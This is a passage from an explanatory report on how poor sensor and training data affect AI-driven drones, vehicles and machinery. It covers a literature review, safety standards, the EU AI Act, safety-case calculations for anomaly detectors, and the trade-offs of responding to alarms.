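If data quality matters this much, studies should show that poor data make machines less dependable. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems*, reviewed the evidence for vehicles, industrial equipment and other physical systems that use AI. The 27 studies they selected from 693 records were published between January 2020 and February 2026.

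They identified 16 concerns about data. Five relate to where data come from and how people or programs handle them, such as tampering or the condition of a sensor. The other 11 relate to the content, such as missing values, noise or wrong labels. The studies use eight kinds of method to assess or manage these problems, and some use more than one:

| Method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Monitoring inputs and predictions during operation | 11 |
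| Recording or verifying where data came from | 7 |
| Combining quality measures into a score | 5 |
| Detecting and adapting to changes in the data | 5 |
| Finding and repairing deficient data | 4 |
| Protecting training data and model updates from corruption | 3 |
| Setting data requirements and checking evidence against them | 1 |
| Delivering data while they are still fresh | 1 |

A fault in the training data can become part of the reference that a monitor later uses. Gopinath and colleagues pieced this pattern together from separate studies, and none of the 27 covers the full life cycle, from setting requirements through data collection and training to operation.

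The clearest example of damage from faulty sensor data is Kabashkin's simulation of a system that monitors hydraulic equipment. The system used federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their raw data. As sensors drifted over successive training rounds, recall fell from 91.1 to 78.3 per cent, meaning the model missed 21.7 per cent of cases instead of 8.9 per cent. Removing the harmful contributions from the model recovered much of the lost recall.

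This supports the premise that bad data can make a machine's decisions worse. It doesn't show that the resulting actions are unacceptable, because the simulation measured missed cases, not accidents. A technician might find the same hydraulic fault at the next inspection. The review also describes a monitor by Lin and colleagues that checks directly whether a machine is about to break a safety rule, because unfamiliar data don't necessarily lead to a violation.

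Byabazaire and colleagues added noise to sensor data and compared a model's prediction error with a trust score they had built from measures of data quality. The correlation was −0.95, where −1 would mean that the error rises in an exact straight line as the score falls. Gopinath and colleagues point out that this shows only that the score tracked the model's error in that experiment. It doesn't establish a separate effect on people's trust or on the trustworthiness of the whole system.

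A strong correlation is also unsurprising when the same added noise affects both quantities. Suppose a score falls by 0.1 and the prediction error rises by 2 metres for each unit of noise. The correlation is exactly −1, but it doesn't show how the score would respond to any other problem. If a barometer then develops a constant bias of 10 metres, the noise doesn't change, so the score could stay high while the predictions become much worse. An operator also can't use the correlation to determine which score is too low for safe flight.

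The review is limited because one author selected and coded the studies, and because the search required words related to trust, so it may have missed ordinary safety engineering that uses other terms. The review found no full-life-cycle study, but this isn't evidence that no manufacturer manages data from beginning to end.

### What the standards ask for

Safety standards mostly require manufacturers to control the risk from bad data rather than to have perfect data. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in road vehicles, lists comparing sensors and checking whether their readings are plausible as ways to detect faults. For the most safety-critical functions, it sets a target that at most 1 per cent of the relevant hardware's failure rate comes from faults that can directly violate a safety goal and that no safety mechanism catches. Robust control and redundancy need this kind of limit.

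ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It calls for manufacturers to identify situations, such as fog, that could make the vehicle behave dangerously, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) builds on ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 for vehicles that use AI. It covers the preparation and maintenance of data sets, the safety argument and monitoring after release.

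The ISO/IEC 5259 series provides measures of data quality and processes for managing it, for analytics and machine learning in any industry. It isn't a safety standard, so a drone maker can't use it to find out how large a height error is acceptable.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the product is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and colleagues list it among the approaches that set objectives without prescribing exactly how to meet them. A manufacturer can therefore argue either that bad data are rare or that the machine tolerates them.

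In its 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers for evidence of how they collected and prepared their data. It also asks them to monitor whether live inputs stay within the conditions they designed the system for. The British Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) goes further in its voluntary guidance, which includes the objective that the system tolerates live inputs inconsistent with its training inputs. The club acknowledges that its objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice.

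| Document | Training data | Live data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Not specifically | Faults in sensors and electronics |
| ISO 21448 | Some guidance | Conditions that defeat a working system |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Preparation and maintenance of data sets | Monitoring after release |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Quality measures and management | Not the main focus |
| UL 4600 | Part of the safety case | Part of the safety case |
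| European aviation guidance | Collection and preparation | Inputs outside the intended conditions |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Quality of training, validation and test data | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Deliberate poisoning | Errors, faults and manipulated inputs |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats training data and live data differently. A summary in the European Commission's *Article 10* describes the data sets behind high-risk AI systems as "free of errors", but no large data set is free of errors. The legal text, as quoted by Davenport (2025) in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, is more realistic. It requires the data to be relevant to and representative enough for the system's intended purpose, but complete and error-free only "to the best extent possible".

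The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems in use to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and to withstand attempts to manipulate them. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. For live data, the law therefore allows the same alternatives that were raised in the objection to the university's claim.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

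Drones and cars are mostly an exception because they are among the products in Section B of Annex I, which have their own safety laws. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* lists the few provisions of the Act that apply directly to these products, and Articles 10 and 15 are not among them. The European Union instead requires regulators to consider the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery into this group, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements that apply by 2 August 2028 to the machinery rules.

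Manufacturers also lack detailed standards for showing that they comply with the Act. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared and that the others were still in development.

### How a detector enters a safety case

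In a safety case, a manufacturer has to argue from a detector's test results to a conclusion about accidents. Bloomfield and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A claim such as "the drone is safe" is too vague to test, so the engineer breaks it into claims that evidence can support or refute.

Suppose the claim is that false satellite positions will cause fewer than five crashes per 100,000 flight hours. The engineer needs evidence for five numbers:

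- how often the position becomes dangerously wrong (λ)
- the share of these errors that the detector misses (m)
- how often the response fails after a correct alarm (r)
- how often the detector raises a false alarm (f)
- how often an unnecessary response causes a crash (h)

If every dangerous error leads to a crash unless the drone responds successfully, the crash rate is:

λ[m + (1 − m)r] + fh

The first part counts crashes from real errors, and the second those from false alarms. Suppose the position becomes dangerously wrong once in 1,000 hours, and the response fails 1 per cent of the time. Suppose also that one in 1,000 unnecessary emergency landings causes a crash, compared with one in 100,000 unnecessary slowdowns. The table shows crashes per 100,000 hours for three designs, assuming that slowing down works as well as landing when the error is real.

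| Errors missed | False alarms | Response | Crashes from errors | Crashes from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | One in 100 hours | Land | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5% | One in 10 hours | Land | 1.5 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.5% | One in 10 hours | Slow down | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

All three designs are much safer than having no detector, which would result in 100 crashes. The more sensitive detector makes the drone almost three times as dangerous if every alarm leads to an emergency landing, but it gives the safest design when paired with the gentler response. So an engineer can't choose a threshold sensibly without knowing what the machine will do when an alarm sounds.

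Obtaining the evidence is harder than doing the arithmetic. An engineer could show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses no more than 2 per cent of errors by testing it on 149 independent errors, provided it catches them all. Lowering the limit to 0.5 per cent would require 598 errors. The UAV-SEAD collection contains altitude anomalies from only 78 flights. Even if a detector caught them all and each flight counted as an independent test, its true miss rate could be as high as 3.8 per cent at the same confidence level. To show that an unnecessary landing causes a crash no more than one time in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 such landings without a crash. Simulation can supply some of this evidence if the engineer can show that it resembles real flight.

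Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend listing "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim, and answering each one. For this detector, a reviewer might object that the tests included only sudden errors, that the checks sometimes take too long, or that the detector uses the same data stream as the sensor it checks, so one fault disables both. In Bloomfield and colleagues' example, the sensor uses machine learning but the programs that guard it don't, because the guards need a higher level of assurance and conventional software is easier to verify. A residual from a fixed subspace would suit such a guard, since it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. A method that refits its subspace during flight is harder to verify, because its behaviour depends on the data it has received.

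The safety case must also remain true after the drone enters service. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that a safety case must include evidence that the system will continue to operate safely, and that the system should log any violation of its requirements. If spoofing became ten times as common, crashes from errors in the first design would rise from 3 to 30 per 100,000 hours, even though the drone had not changed. The operator would have to notice this and revise the case.

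### Choosing a response to an alarm

An alarm protects people only when the machine or a person acts on it. Bloomfield and colleagues list several levels of response, from a temporary course correction or reduced speed to a temporary halt or abandoning the mission, and each of these can itself cause harm.

If there is time, gathering more data is often a good first step. The monitor described by Duracz and colleagues can let the drone continue, request more data or call for a change of course. The drone can take extra photographs or switch on its satellite receiver, but both use energy, so the monitor requests more data only when confidence in the safety of the planned route is too low. If confidence is too low and no resources are left, the monitor raises an alert.

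Ignoring a suspect sensor keeps the machine working only if other sensors can replace it. Ignoring the sensor is dangerous when its reading is correct, such as when a radar detects a pedestrian that both lidars miss because they are covered in ice.

Slowing down gives a car or a hovering drone more time, but an aeroplane that slows too much stalls. Hard braking is also risky for a car in traffic. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the one in front brakes hard because of a false alarm. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car covers 45 metres before it starts to brake and, with equally good brakes, can't stop in time. Slowing gently would probably avoid the collision, but it would give less protection if the alarm were real.

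Landing or stopping completely is safe only in a suitable place. A drone may be above a crowd or a lake when the alarm sounds, and a car may be on a level crossing. Landing also requires a reliable height estimate, which the drone may lack if its barometer caused the alarm.

Asking an operator helps only if the operator has enough time and information. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres in the ten seconds an operator might need to understand a warning. The operator also has to know which data the program rejected, why, and how the machine is already responding. Gopinath and colleagues found only one study in which a system told an operator about unfamiliar data, and none that tested how operators interpret or act on such information.

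Repeated responses can be harmful even if each one is mild. Duracz and colleagues warn that false alarms can destabilise a system that would otherwise have stayed safe and stable. Suppose a drone's satellite receiver and camera give positions 3 metres apart, and the receiver's score keeps crossing the threshold. Each time the program switches between the two, the estimated position jumps by 3 metres, and the drone lurches to correct an error that doesn't exist. The program can switch less often by waiting until the receiver has passed every check for, say, ten seconds before using it again.

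ACE's plan to send suspect readings to an analyst would work well for data that someone examines after a flight. During the flight, the drone also needs a safe way to behave until the analyst responds.
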